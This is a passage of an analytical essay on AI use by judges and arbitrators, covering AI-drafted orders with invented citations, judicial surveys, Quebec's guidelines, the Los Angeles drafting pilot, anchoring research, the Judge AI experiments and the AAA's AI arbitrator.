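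Both judges gave their explanations in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the committee, wrote to them. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, against a chambers policy that he had communicated only verbally. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case. Both said that their chambers had mistakenly issued an early draft before the usual checks, but neither said whether he had read it himself. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) said this raised questions about how closely the judges examine rulings issued under their names.

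Neals called the episode "unforeseeable", which is odd because he already had a policy against using AI this way. He has now put the ban in writing. Wingate requires a second clerk to review every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached. His measures look more useful because they can catch errors even when someone breaks the rules on AI. The printed cases would not have exposed the four nonexistent declarations, but a second clerk who checked the record should have.

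The consequences for the judges were mild. Each said he had taken appropriate action over the intern's or clerk's conduct, but did not say what that action was. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Grassley commended both judges for acknowledging their mistakes and called for permanent AI policies. Neither the letters nor the committee's response mentions a penalty for either judge, but someone may have filed a misconduct complaint that isn't public, since such complaints are largely confidential.

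Lawyers who make similar mistakes fare worse. Grassley (2025) cited fines of $2,000 and $5,000 and a judge's removal of three lawyers from a case. In another case assigned to Wingate, a magistrate judge had required a lawyer to explain under oath how nonexistent authorities got into a brief. Wingate's reply to Grassley did not address the difference in treatment.

The quickest remedy was therefore to tell the judge. It worked because the mistakes were obvious to anyone who knew the case, and experienced lawyers spotted them. Someone without a lawyer might not check whether a quoted decision contains the quotation, and might hesitate to accuse the judge of inventing it. Wingate's first refusal also shows how little a party can do when a judge corrects an order but won't explain it, since few litigants can count on a Senate committee to take an interest.

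### What federal judges say about their own use

A Quebec ruling also contained invented cases, so the problem extends beyond these two chambers and beyond the United States. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges to find out how common AI use is among them. They sampled bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges in proportion to their numbers, and emailed the survey in December 2025. Of the judges sampled, 112 (22.3 percent) replied, including only six appeals judges.

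Just over 60 percent had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. They used legal research products more than general chatbots. The 110 judges who answered a question about what they used AI for gave these replies, among others:

| Use by the judge | Share | Number of judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal research | 30.0% | 33 |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% | 17 |
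| Informing decisions | 4.5% | 5 |
| Editing orders, opinions and other case documents | 2.7% | 3 |
| Drafting such documents | 1.8% | 2 |
| Making decisions | 1.8% | 2 |

The answer "make decisions", which two judges chose, is the hardest to interpret because the researchers did not define it. It could cover anything from a scheduling question to a verdict. If the sample were typical, about 30 federal judges would give the same answer, but with only two replies the real number could be much smaller or several times larger. For an answer that half the judges gave, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Judges who disliked the subject or had something to hide may also have ignored the email.

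Fifteen of the judges surveyed reported using a listed tool in their work but also ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Others did not know what their staff did. About a third of the judges permitted AI in their chambers, 20.4 percent formally prohibited it, and 24.1 percent had no official policy. One judge recalled a clerk who asked an AI for a legal memo out of curiosity and found that 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake.

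Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, who co-wrote the survey, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area he knows well, but only after he has decided the outcome. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* describes two state judges who also use AI for drafting after they decide. Deciding first is safer than Nevada's process for unemployment appeals, where the draft already contains an outcome. It does not fully answer Tasioulas's objection to reasons written after the decision, because the AI may supply an argument the judge had not thought of. But if the judge checks that argument and is persuaded by it, she can honestly defend it as her own.

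### If judges are immune too

Judicial immunity seems to pose a problem for the argument that only those who can answer for a decision should make it. A machine can't pay damages or feel the force of a reprimand, but Parlade doesn't have to pay damages either, and judges are seldom reprimanded. Someone who loses a case because of a judge's mistake usually bears the loss herself, whether the judge is a human or a machine.

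Judges' immunity from lawsuits is a good reply to anyone who opposes AI judges because nobody could sue them, but it is a weaker reply to the objection about reasons. The Supreme Court explained in *Butz v. Economou* (1978) that safeguards within the judicial process, such as the adversarial hearing, precedent and the correction of errors on appeal, reduce the need for damages claims. Judges are immune partly because the losing side can read their reasons and ask another court to reject them, which is the main way courts hold judges accountable.

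Supporters of AI judges could accept all of that and reply that an appeals court can correct a machine's ruling just as well. They are largely right about questions of law, which the appeals court normally decides afresh, so a losing party who can afford to appeal still gets a human judge's reasons. But the argument fails for the disputed parents, because the appeals court relies on the trial judge to have decided whom to believe. Immunity therefore does little to weaken the case for having a human decide at trial, where an appeal is least able to replace that human decision.

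The parties also need to know when that human decision is missing. On 31 July 2025, days after Neals and Wingate withdrew their orders, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent interim guidance to federal judges and staff. The Administrative Office (2025) later told Grassley that the guidance advises against delegating decisions to AI, recommends checking all AI output and reminds users that they are accountable for the result. On disclosure, it recommends only that they consider whether to tell anyone they used AI. A rule requiring judges to identify any finding that AI had drafted would be more useful to a litigant than a right to sue, because the litigant could ask the appeals court not to defer to that finding until the judge had confirmed it as her own.

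## Court rules that keep AI advisory, in Quebec and Los Angeles

Courts can also try to keep AI-drafted findings out of rulings. In 2026, Quebec's courts issued joint guidelines that ask judges not to use AI for legal reasoning. In Los Angeles County, about half a dozen civil judges have software that drafts rulings, which they must review and edit. Officials in both places insist that the judge decides, but a Los Angeles judge may see a proposed answer before deciding.

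### Invented cases in a fraud judgment

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment in a commercial fraud case cited case law that did not exist. The defendants have appealed the judgment, which is for more than C$120 million. According to National's *Where's the source for this?*, they allege that the judgment includes fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions, but nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI. The lawyer Kyla Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, writes as if the judge's use of AI were established.

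The invented cases could have come from a party's brief. A judge who copied a citation from one without looking it up could put a fake case in her judgment without using AI. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that by 4 November a database listed 284 Canadian decisions that mention faulty use of AI, 230 of them involving nonexistent cases. Most such decisions concern people who represent themselves. Justice David Masuhara of British Columbia, whom National interviewed, asks parties for the full text of the decisions they rely on, which would usually expose an invented case wherever it came from.

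Using AI would not necessarily get a judgment overturned on appeal either. In *Cojocaru* (2013), a trial judge had copied 321 of his judgment's 368 paragraphs from one side's submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying alone does not invalidate a judgment. A judgment is set aside only if a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not considered the issues and decided them independently. Lee thinks a judgment written with AI would probably fail this test. That seems too confident, since a judgment mostly copied from one party's submissions passed it. Citing a case that doesn't exist is more damaging, because the judge cannot have read it.

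### What Quebec's judges may use AI for

The episode added to a sense of urgency among the judges working on rules, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). The heads of the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Québec and the municipal courts signed the guidelines on 31 August. The text, Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, consists of recommendations and mentions no penalty for ignoring them.

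Under the guidelines, judges should not use generative AI to analyse facts, weigh evidence, assess credibility, decide the outcome or draft any of the reasoning. They may consider using it to correct or translate text they have already written, to put events they have selected in chronological order, or to find information in a particular document. They may also ask for a strictly descriptive summary. They must check everything against the source, and they cannot blame the tool for an error.

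The permission to correct or translate does not cover draft judgments, so a judge could have AI polish a speech but not a ruling. New South Wales also bars its judges from using generative AI to edit or proofread judgments, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. Quebec's courts have no approved, secure tool, so the draft would go to an outside company. A chatbot can also change the meaning of a sentence while tidying it, for example by turning "may have known" into "knew".

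The permission to summarise is harder to apply. Under the guidelines, a tool may help report what someone said, but only the judge may choose what is relevant or credible. A one-page summary of 60 pages of testimony has to leave most of it out, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without some idea of what is relevant. Judges should also keep confidential or identifiable information, and notes on current cases, out of these tools. According to an optional checklist attached to the guidelines, very little material about a pending decision falls outside the protected categories.

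### One motion under each design

The Los Angeles judges use Learned Hand, a program from a company of the same name, which former law clerk Shlomo Klapper founded in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, it condenses hundreds of pages of motions and can draft tentative rulings using samples of a judge's writing style. The pilot costs a little over $300,000, runs into early 2027, and covers several kinds of civil motion, including summary judgment motions. The contract would allow limited use in criminal cases later. Klapper says courts in ten states already use the program.

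Suppose a shopper slips on a wet supermarket floor and sues. The store asks for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial if no important fact is genuinely in dispute. Its manager states that staff inspected the aisle 15 minutes before the fall. On page 212 of a 300-page file, another customer testifies that she saw the puddle "a good while" earlier. If a jury could reasonably conclude from this that staff had time to find the water, the case should go to trial.

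| Stage | Los Angeles, using Learned Hand for the whole task | Under Quebec's guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the file | The tool summarises it | The judge reads it, and may have a tool search a document |
| Arranging the facts | The tool selects and orders them | The judge selects them, and a tool may put them in date order |
| Reaching an outcome | The tool proposes one | The judge decides |
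| Writing the reasons | The tool drafts them, and the judge reviews and edits | The judge writes them without AI |
| The judge's first view | On reading the summary or the draft | While reading the file |

In Los Angeles, the tool might mention the inspection, leave out the customer's remark and draft a ruling for the store. Klapper says a process called Deep Verify checks every sentence of a draft against its sources, which the judge can open through links. That should catch an invented case, but it would do less to catch the missing remark on page 212, because no sentence in the draft refers to it. The judge could follow every link, find that each source supports the text, and still deny the shopper a trial.

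The shopper would have one more chance, because California judges often publish a tentative ruling before the hearing, where her lawyer could point to page 212. But by then the judge would already have adopted a ruling for the store, and the lawyer would have to change the judge's mind.

A judge following Quebec's guidelines should come across the remark before she forms a view, though she might still skim past it on page 212 of a long file late in the day. Searching the customer's testimony for "puddle" would help, and the guidelines allow it if she first removes anything confidential or identifying.

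### A clerk's draft and a machine's draft

Nathan Hochman, Los Angeles County's district attorney, thinks AI could save judges time on repetitive motions but calls its use to generate rulings "problematic". He argues that a proposed outcome greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot made the same point anonymously. Even a draft that a judge rejects becomes her reference point, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

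The court's spokesman, Rob Oftring, replied that research attorneys and law clerks have long helped judges with summaries, analysis and drafts, without taking over the decision. It is fair to point out that judges don't write every word themselves, but this doesn't answer Hochman, who had said that a clerk's proposal influences the judge too. If Hochman is right, the use of clerks shows only that courts have long tolerated anchoring.

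A judge can ask a clerk who has read the file what he left out of his draft and why. If she asks a program the same question, its answer may not describe how it produced the draft. Clerks also make different mistakes from one another, but if a program tends to overlook vague testimony about time, it could do so in every courtroom that uses it.

The comparison with clerks is stronger when the alternative is delay. Klapper recalls cases that sat on his desk for almost a year because he didn't have five spare hours to read the motions. A careful machine draft could serve the parties better than a hurried human one. *You Couldn’t Make it Up*, a post on Administrative Law Matters, suggests that AI could also help public officials give clearer and better-justified reasons than they would alone, but warns that a lazy decision-maker might let the AI make the decision.

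### What trials have measured

There is good evidence that lawyers and judges are prone to anchoring. In an experiment that Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack published in 2006, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a three proposed about five months on average, and those who rolled a nine proposed about eight months. A draft ruling might influence a judge less than the dice did, because the judge can test its reasons, or it might influence the judge more, because people know that dice are irrelevant.

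Most evidence on AI drafts concerns speed and quality. In a 2025 trial led by Daniel Schwarcz, law students did six legal tasks with a legal AI tool, with a general reasoning model or without AI. Both tools raised productivity on most tasks, by 34 to 140 percent for the general model, but that model also introduced some invented material. The trial did not test whether a mistaken draft led students to the wrong conclusion.

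Quebec's Superior Court ran an AI pilot between December 2025 and March 2026, before the joint guidelines. The court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes nine AI tools that 22 volunteer judges, about 11 percent of the court's judges, used in 893 sessions. More than half of the sessions were with a writing assistant. The court set the tools to refuse requests for draft judgments, legal interpretation, summaries of long texts or help with a decision. It strongly discouraged AI use outside the project. The judgment La Presse reported on predates the pilot.

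Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 16 agreed that the tools had been useful without undermining their autonomy, and none reported that AI had influenced a decision. These answers are weak evidence about anchoring, because the tools were supposed to refuse the requests most likely to cause it and people seldom notice when they have been anchored. The court had planned a control group but dropped it because supporting the participants took so much effort.

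The court documented fewer than ten hallucinations across all the sessions and its own tests. The true number could be higher, since the count includes only mistakes that somebody noticed. During testing, a tool that corrected legal citations invented an author's first name. Judges gave this tool a 91 percent approval rating, and the court suggests in its report that they may not notice such rare errors. Only 9 of the 19 judges agreed that the tools' answers needed significant checking before use.

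A better test for Los Angeles would use motions that judges have already decided, so no litigant would be at risk. Researchers could prepare 100 drafts that each omit a decisive piece of evidence. One group of judges would read the draft first, and another would record a view of the file before reading the draft. If the first group reached the wrong result in 30 cases and the second in 10, reading the draft first would have caused about 20 wrong rulings. The court would learn whether "review and edit" is enough.

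### Dividing the work instead of sharing it

Some legal scholars think courts should divide work between judges and machines instead of asking judges to supervise machines. A court would break judging into tasks and, after testing the machine, give it those that never needed a judge, such as scheduling, transcribing hearings or removing names from published rulings. The judge would do the rest herself. Where the judge's and the machine's contributions to a task can't be separated, the court would openly choose which of them does it, even if that means banning AI from the task.

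The argument for this is that people who monitor machines pay less attention to rare errors over time, especially when the machine handles part of a job and they are busy with the rest. They also lose skills they no longer practise. The promise of human review can make matters worse if it leads a court to buy a drafting tool that it would never trust to decide alone.

Quebec's guidelines come close to this division, whereas the Los Angeles pilot mixes the two kinds of work. On the supermarket motion, a divided system could have the machine check that every page the parties cite exists and contains the words they quote. This check is tedious for a person and has a right or wrong answer. The judge would then decide whether "a good while" was long enough to matter.

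The division is less clear in practice. Judge Parlade in Nevada denied five of Phillips's motions because they lacked a required phrase, and checking for a phrase looks like clerical work. A court would need a further rule that no clerical check, by a machine or a person, can end a matter until the judge has looked at it. Summaries are also hard to classify, because they save the most reading but also determine what the judge reads.

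Dividing the work also gives up some benefits of collaboration. A tool that reads the judge's finished reasons and lists evidence she has not mentioned might have found page 212. Quebec's guidelines rule this out because it would mean sending a draft judgment to an AI and asking it what is relevant. If the tool is secure, this kind of check seems a better use of AI than drafting, since the judge already has a view to defend or change.

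### Constraints and how people could evade them

AI stays advisory only if the judge has the time, knowledge and power to reject its advice. Court rules can help by limiting the tasks AI is used for, having the judge record a view before seeing the AI's advice, and allowing enough time for review. Logs, disclosure and outside audits let other people check that the judge was able to disagree.

A list of permitted tasks prevents a machine from choosing which facts count. Users can most easily get around it by calling a forbidden task something else, such as asking for a "summary" that ends with who should win. Software can refuse some requests, but Quebec's Superior Court admits that its restrictions would not stop a determined user. Its tools were set to refuse long documents, yet six of the 19 judges reported using them to summarise texts or documents, though these may have been short. Staff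 are another way around the list, since the Quebec guidelines cover judges' use of AI, and a survey by Canadian Lawyer found only three courts with rules for law clerks. The case of Judge Neals's intern shows that an AI's work can reach a ruling without the judge using the program.

Recording the judge's view first is the most direct protection against anchoring. On Quebec's optional checklist, judges indicate whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a trace of it. In the supermarket case, "Deny, because page 212 leaves the time open" would be enough. But a busy judge could write "grant" after two minutes, or look at the draft first and write her view afterwards. The software could make this harder by withholding the draft until she entered an outcome, a reason and the page that supports it. She would have to read the file to do that, so the court would lose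 much of the time it hoped to save, though it would still save the time she spends writing.

A log of that first view, the prompts, the output and the judge's edits would help show how a judge reached her ruling, which Phillips could not prove. It would not include anything she typed into a chatbot on her own phone. Courts would resist giving the log to the parties, because judges deliberate in secret and Quebec's guidelines apply that secrecy to AI use. A higher court could perhaps inspect it privately when a party raises a serious doubt.

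Courts have different rules on disclosing AI use. The Victorian Law Reform Commission lists Colombia among the places that require disclosure, while England and New Zealand do not. California's judges need only consider disclosing their use of generative AI in material for the public, and officials confirmed that the Los Angeles judges don't have to disclose using Learned Hand. Quebec's guidelines don't require disclosure either. Lee objects that this leaves lawyers to discover AI use by checking every citation.

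A duty to disclose AI use would help the losing side know which parts of a ruling to check, but a court could meet it by adding the same sentence to the end of every ruling. UNESCO's draft guidelines more usefully suggest putting AI-written text in quotation marks and citing the tool. That would still depend on judges knowing when they had used AI, and the Canadian Judicial Council (2024) warned that some may be using generative AI without realising it.

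Judges need enough time to review a draft so that they don't approve it by default. At a minute a page, the supermarket file takes five hours to read. A judge with 45 minutes could read the draft and check 30 cited passages, but she could not look for what the draft had left out. A court could set a minimum reading time for each file, though a judge could leave the file open without reading it. The court could also undo the rule by assigning more cases to judges who rule faster. According to Quebec's guidelines, the need to check can cancel out the apparent gain in efficiency. A court should work out whether it would before signing a contract.

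An outside audit can find errors that no single judge would notice, such as an AI tool's tendency to skip vague testimony. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, would require a public body to justify such a tool in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to see and approve the justification. Los Angeles could meet part of this requirement with the test on old motions.

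Choosing an auditor is difficult because courts have to be independent of the government. Quebec's Superior Court depended on the justice ministry for money and technical support but did not want the ministry to influence how the tools behaved. An auditor who reported only to the judges would avoid that problem but might be reluctant to embarrass them. Auditors also need to return often, because otherwise a supplier could truthfully advertise an audit of a version that judges no longer use. When Microsoft changed the model behind the Quebec tools, their behaviour changed so much that the court had to test them all again, which delayed the project by several weeks.

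## AI as the decider, in arbitration and in experiments

Quebec's guidelines and the Los Angeles pilot both assume that a judge should decide and a machine may at most help. Some scholars disagree. They argue that if a machine gets more cases right, insisting on a human judge means some people lose cases they should have won. The machine would also be cheaper and faster, and it wouldn't get tired. A court could test it on thousands of old cases before using it on new ones.

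### The argument from better outcomes

Millar and Kerr, in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, make a general version of this argument about expert work. Their main example is Watson, a computer that beat the two best players of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011 and that IBM later adapted for medicine. Like the learning machines Matthias described, Watson gave answers its programmers couldn't predict. Millar and Kerr think anyone committed to evidence-based practice would struggle to justify keeping control of a task that such a system did better. They also note that human experts can't reduce their own skill to rules, which weakens the objection that nobody can fully explain what the machine does.

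Legal decisions are often harder to check than medical ones, where a doctor can find out whether the patient recovered. No later event shows whether a judge read a contract correctly, so for most legal questions a "better" decision has to mean something like one that good lawyers would accept.

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Volokh is willing to accept an AI judge whose opinions persuade experts. In his test, the experts compare the program's work with that of human professionals without knowing which is which. He names the test after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. The program passes if it does at least as well as an average professional. It doesn't have to be mistaken for a human, as in Turing's test, or understand anything.

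In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that American law already lets agencies use machine learning in both individual decisions and rule-making, if they use it carefully. Courts are wary when Congress gives public power to private parties, who may serve their own interests, but an algorithm has no interests and officials choose its goal. Coglianese and Lehr also argue that due process allows such use. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the cost to the government of better procedures, so a program that makes fewer mistakes for less money does well.

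Much depends on how carefully officials choose the system's goal. DOGE's staff chose one for ChatGPT when they looked for humanities grants to cancel, but never defined that goal. Coglianese and Lehr show that an agency could lawfully use a good system, but this doesn't establish that anyone could answer for its individual decisions.

### The Judge AI experiments

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago compared a language model with real judges in *Judge AI* (2025). They reused an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who had given 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a simulated appeal. An international tribunal had convicted the defendant of helping others commit war crimes, and the judges had to uphold or reverse the conviction. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether precedent supported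 the conviction.

Precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percentage points. By contrast, GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that Posner and Saran tested, followed precedent and was not swayed by how sympathetic the defendant was, much like law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it behave more like the judges, with little success. They describe it as a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the rules and disregards other considerations.

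Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested a newer model, GPT-5, with an experiment that Spamann and Daniel Klerman had run on 61 federal judges. The question was which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time.

The judges appear to have performed poorly in both experiments, though the numbers may overstate this. Some judges in the car accident case had to apply a flexible standard instead of a firm rule, so their departures from the expected answer may have been judgment calls. The cases were also unusually tidy, because the researchers had written the materials around one legal question and nobody had to decide whether a witness was lying. Running GPT-5 many times is more like asking one judge the same question repeatedly than like asking many judges, so every litigant would be exposed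 to any blind spot it has.

The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character, and this is the most awkward finding for both sides. Tasioulas had objected that a machine's reasons might play no part in its decision, but the same seems to be true of these experienced human judges. The finding also weakens Volokh's test, because expert readers might well have found the opinions persuasive, yet could not have learned from them that an unsympathetic defendant stood a worse chance. A machine's persuasive opinions could hide the real cause of its decisions in the same way. Spamann and Klöhn discovered the bias only by changing the defendant and comparing the results, a check that a court could run far more easily on a program than on its own judges.

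### Sounding like a judge

A legal scholar at the University of Graz replied to Volokh in 2026 that a text can read like a judicial opinion without being one. In her view, it also matters how a judge reaches a decision and whether the judge understands why they are doing it. She borrows Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it, as a parrot would if it said "objection" at the right moment.

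She divides judging into finding the facts, assessing them under the law and justifying the result, and argues that AI falls short at all three. Fact-finding requires social skills, such as questioning a witness and noticing hesitation. Justification requires the judge's own reasons, whereas other people extract the explanation of an AI's output afterwards. She considers these differences of kind, so better models won't remove them, and on this view GPT-5's perfect score is irrelevant to whether AI can judge.

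Her first objection has little force where there are no witnesses. The rest of her argument depends on her definition of judging, which she takes from how democracies under the rule of law now conceive of judges. She accepts that a society could have AI judges if it radically rethought the judiciary's role. That shows how large the change would be, but supporters of AI judges can reply that they are proposing that change. Her definition is also about judges who act in the name of the state. Arbitrators don't, and AI has come closest to deciding cases in arbitration.

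### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private person settle their dispute, and courts normally enforce the result, called an award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that has run such cases since 1926, launched its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. At first it accepted only construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). By December 2026 it also accepted commercial disputes with the same limits. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards.

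The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its web page *AI Arbitrator* describe the following process.

| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filing | Notifies the other side | The claimant pays $2,500, and the respondent agrees or refuses |
| Submissions | Summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities | The parties confirm or correct the summaries |
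| Appointment | Picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's list | The arbitrator discloses any conflict of interest, and a party may object |
| Case summary | Sets out the positions, key issues and a timeline | The parties comment |
| Analysis | Summarises the key issues, then analyses them | The arbitrator edits the summaries and comments on the analysis |
| Award | Drafts an award with brief reasons | The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it, and signs |

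Suppose a subcontractor claims $40,000 for extra walls, and the main contractor says it never approved them. If the software summarizes an email as "discussing" the walls when the email approved them, the subcontractor can correct the summary. But the software's analysis might then include the argument that an email doesn't count as the written approval the contract requires. The parties never see that analysis or the draft award, so the subcontractor would learn of the argument only after she had lost. She could ask the arbitrator to fix a clerical, typographical or arithmetical error, but not to reconsider the decision.

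This counts as drafting on the scale used for Nevada's tool, and the AAA insists that the arbitrator decides. Under its rules, however, the parties consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision", which the arbitrator then reviews. The arbitrator has more opportunities to intervene than a Nevada referee because she sees the issues and the analysis before the draft exists. But she also sees the software's output at every stage before she has to state her own view, so the worry about anchoring applies here too. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* complained in March 2026 that the AAA had published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the file. The award is due five business days after the parties' deadline for comments.

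Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the American Arbitration Association (AAA) tool had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 percent and decisions 20 to 25 percent faster. In October 2025, before the launch, its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed similar figures to "early testing", so they can't have come from ordinary cases. The AAA also told reporters that a case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of at least 40 percent. That is hard to reconcile with the rules, which allow 40 business days for the response, the two main submissions and the reply, and another five for the award. If everyone uses the time allowed, a case takes nine weeks even without the stage for comments.

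Speed and cost are also easier to measure. The AAA's web page gives no figure for how often arbitrators changed the draft, which would be better evidence of who is deciding.

California may have banned the AAA's AI arbitrator. On 30 September 2026 the governor signed a law that bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* had warned that an earlier version of the bill, with nearly the same wording, would make the AI arbitrator "virtually unusable". The AAA could answer that its arbitrators delegate nothing because they review everything, although its own phrase "preliminary decision" weakens that argument. Federal arbitration law might also override the ban. Legislators had dropped a clause that made arbitrators responsible for every aspect of an award, as CalMatters' *SB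 574* (2026) shows. The clause would have been useful because it applied no matter how much help the arbitrator had.

### LaPaglia v. Valve and a Quebec award

John LaPaglia's complaint was different because he had never agreed to the use of AI. He took a claim against the video game company Valve to arbitration under the American Arbitration Association and lost. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas and New Year holidays. In April 2025, LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

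LaPaglia alleged that the award contained statements that were untrue or not in the record, including a passage about the gaming platform Roblox. The arbitrator had also mentioned using ChatGPT for writing in the past and wanting to finish before a trip. LaPaglia's side had asked ChatGPT about the award, which answered that it was probably AI-generated. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called the claim "iffy" partly because it relied on that answer. A chatbot can't reliably recognise its own writing, and a person can write two pages a day over the holidays. The unexplained statements are better evidence, though people also add things they half remember.

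The court dismissed the case in December 2025 without deciding any of this. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the court had no jurisdiction, because the case raised no question of federal law and was worth less than the required $75,000. LaPaglia might have struggled even if the court had heard the case, because the Federal Arbitration Act lets a court set aside an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and the court generally can't examine the reasoning. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, doubts that an invented citation would be enough on its own to set aside an award.

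In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award after concluding that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result. The arbitrator had dismissed a housing provider's C$1,225,000 claim against a public health body as too late. Mondaq's *When AI Hallucinates The Law* reports that the award cited four court decisions that did not exist, an article nobody could trace, and a real decision that had nothing to do with the point. These sources made up most of the award's legal basis. The court would not annul every award with a false reference. Mondaq's *Delegating To AI* says the court considered the nature of the breach, its effect on the integrity of the proceedings, and its impact on the award.

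The arbitrator may nevertheless have been right. The contract gave the provider 90 days to submit a dispute, and its association had waited about three years. A new arbitrator could easily reach the same result. The argument from better outcomes implies that annulling a correct award wastes money, but the court thought the parties were entitled to a decision by the person they had chosen.

### Ten thousand cases

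The argument from better outcomes has to prove that machines leave fewer mistakes uncorrected after appeal. Suppose human judges decide 10,000 cases and get 800 wrong, and appeals correct 60 percent of the mistakes. If a machine gets only 400 wrong but appeals correct just 20 percent of them, 320 mistakes remain, the same number as with human judges.

| | Human judges | Machine | Machine with equally effective appeals |
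| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decisions | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Corrected on appeal | 480 | 80 | 240 |
| Left standing | 320 | 320 | 160 |

The machine is twice as accurate, but just as many people end up with a wrong result. The correction rate could fall if fluent writing obscures an opinion's weak point, if appeal judges assume that the machine is usually right, or if losers give up because nobody can tell them what to challenge. So a test that counts only first decisions, as the Judge AI experiments do, can't show whether a whole system would improve. The last column suggests aiming to keep appeals to a person working as well as they do now, because a machine that decides first would then clearly be better.

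Although both systems have the same total of 320, with the machine 400 fewer people get a wrong decision in the first place, and 400 fewer have to win an appeal, which might take a year and cost more than the claim. The total leaves out this large benefit. It also counts a mistaken parking fine and a mistaken eviction as one error each.

Who the 320 people are also matters. Different judges make different mistakes, while a program might make the same mistake for everyone who is paid in cash. If that mistake causes 200 of its remaining errors, people paid in cash bear most of the harm. But fixing the program once would prevent those 200 errors next year, and nobody can fix 50 judges at once. Robodebt shows that such a fix is not automatic, because the department kept making the same mistake even though tribunals kept finding it.

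The calculation also depends on someone knowing which decisions are wrong. It leaves out people who rightly lost, and Tasioulas would say a judge still owes them reasons.

Arbitration is different because courts hardly ever correct an arbitrator's mistakes about the facts or the law, so about 800 of the human arbitrators' errors would stand, compared with about 400 of the machine's. The case for a more accurate machine is therefore strongest where nobody can appeal, but no published comparison shows that the AAA's tool is more accurate than human arbitrators.

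### Whether consent can replace culpability

The argument against robot decision-makers began with the legal power they would have over people. An arbitrator has that power only because the parties gave it to her. Two companies could agree to settle a $40,000 dispute by tossing a coin, and the loser would have little basis for complaint. If they choose a machine instead, it seems odd to object on their behalf that it can't be guilty of anything. The parties can also agree to a decision without stated reasons, as parties to American arbitrations often have.

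Consent therefore answers the objection about answerability fairly well for people who could have refused, but it may not make an award by a machine alone enforceable. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the Federal Arbitration Act basically requires courts to enforce agreements and awards on their terms, but that an award no human had signed off on would be open to question.

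Consent doesn't do the same for culpability. Suppose someone at a software supplier secretly adjusts a model to favour large contractors. The parties agreed to the risk of honest mistakes but not to fraud, and the person who made the change is as guilty as if the parties had never signed. Consent does remove liability. Under the rules of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the association and the arbitrator "cannot be held liable for any action or omission", and the parties promise not to call the arbitrator to testify. Human arbitrators have long had similar protection, much as judges do. But this protection fits poorly with the AAA's assurance that accountability "stays human", because the subcontractor who lost over her email can name the responsible person but can't sue or question that person under oath.

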